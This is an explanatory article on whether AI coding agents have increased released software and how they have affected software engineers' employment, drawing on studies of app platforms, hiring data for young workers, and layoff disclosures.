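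There may also not be enough people who want the extra software. Demirer and colleagues studied four platforms that distribute apps, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, though only slightly on some platforms. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor, or people don't have time to find and try them. These figures exclude software that companies build for their own use, where Narayanan and Kapoor see the most room for growth.

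Part of the gap probably comes from how output is counted. Agents tend to write wordy code, so 17 times as many lines doesn't mean 17 times as much work. A project that publishes a new version every month will have twelve releases a year, however many improvements each one contains. This makes the drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases hard to interpret. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so they can't say whether releases got better.

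The gap shows that writing code faster hasn't led to a similar increase in released software, but it is much weaker evidence that no future model could do the rest of the work.

### Engineers' jobs so far

The number of software engineers in the US is still growing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, which found that since ChatGPT's release the number has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that difference would leave 8% or 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. The study defines software engineers by skills instead of job titles, so it includes many people outside traditional programming. It leaves out the self-employed, so it would count engineers' departures to start their own businesses as lost jobs.

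Young workers have done worse. The latest update from a Stanford group, from August 2026, covers jobs that are highly exposed to AI, including software. Voss reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in these jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap, which was 15% a year earlier, comes from companies hiring less, not from layoffs. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on written knowledge, while experienced workers gained ground in those that rely on knowledge gained on the job.

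We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing work that companies can describe clearly, but its timing makes the cause uncertain. The blogger Haldar notes that when the Stanford group controlled for other influences in an earlier update, the decline started in 2024, not in late 2022 when ChatGPT came out. He also mentions low interest rates and the hiring boom during the pandemic, after which hiring would have fallen with or without AI.

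Figures on new hiring are mixed. According to a 2026 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which Voss cites, entry-level hiring has fallen by 65% since 2019 at big technology companies and by 75% at young startups. Engineers rose from 46% to 55% of all hires, but companies may not have hired more of them, since a 16% fall in total hiring would have kept the number the same. The comparison also starts well before today's coding tools, so it includes the whole pandemic boom and what followed. Haldar adds that vacancies for engineers can increase while the number of juniors with a job falls, since vacancies reflect what companies plan rather than what they have already done.

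The longer history supports the idea that narrow coding jobs are the most vulnerable. In *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, DeLong counts about 500,000 computer programmers in the US in 1995. By 2025 there were 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, whose jobs include more of deciding what to build and delivering it. Most of that shift happened before language models could write useful code. However, some of it may be because employers started calling programmers developers.

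### Why jobs reveal little about skill

Companies can cut engineers without having an AI that can replace them. When the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people in February, its founder pointed to recent improvements in AI. But the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist there reported very limited gains in productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor say that every story they examined about AI-driven layoffs among software engineers looked similar.

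They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they were already using. Cuts made in anticipation show what executives believe about future models, and those beliefs may be wrong.

New York State has asked companies since March 2025 whether automation was a reason for a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. The count is probably too low, because a company has little to gain from saying yes. The count would also miss most of the effect if companies mainly respond to AI by hiring fewer people.

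Employment can stay high even when AI is very capable. A bank may keep its engineers because a regulator wants a person to approve each change, or because it hasn't yet worked out how to operate without them. A software company may keep its engineers because customers ask for ten times as many features. In each case, the AI might already be able to do everything the engineers did a year ago.

Hiring also affects how many people will be able to do the human part of the work later. According to Voss, juniors used to gain judgement by spending about a decade writing code from clear instructions and having seniors correct it. If companies stop hiring juniors and find no other way to train them, fewer people in the 2030s will understand a system well enough to answer for it. Companies might then leave more decisions to AI because they can't find qualified people, whether or not the AI decides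 well.
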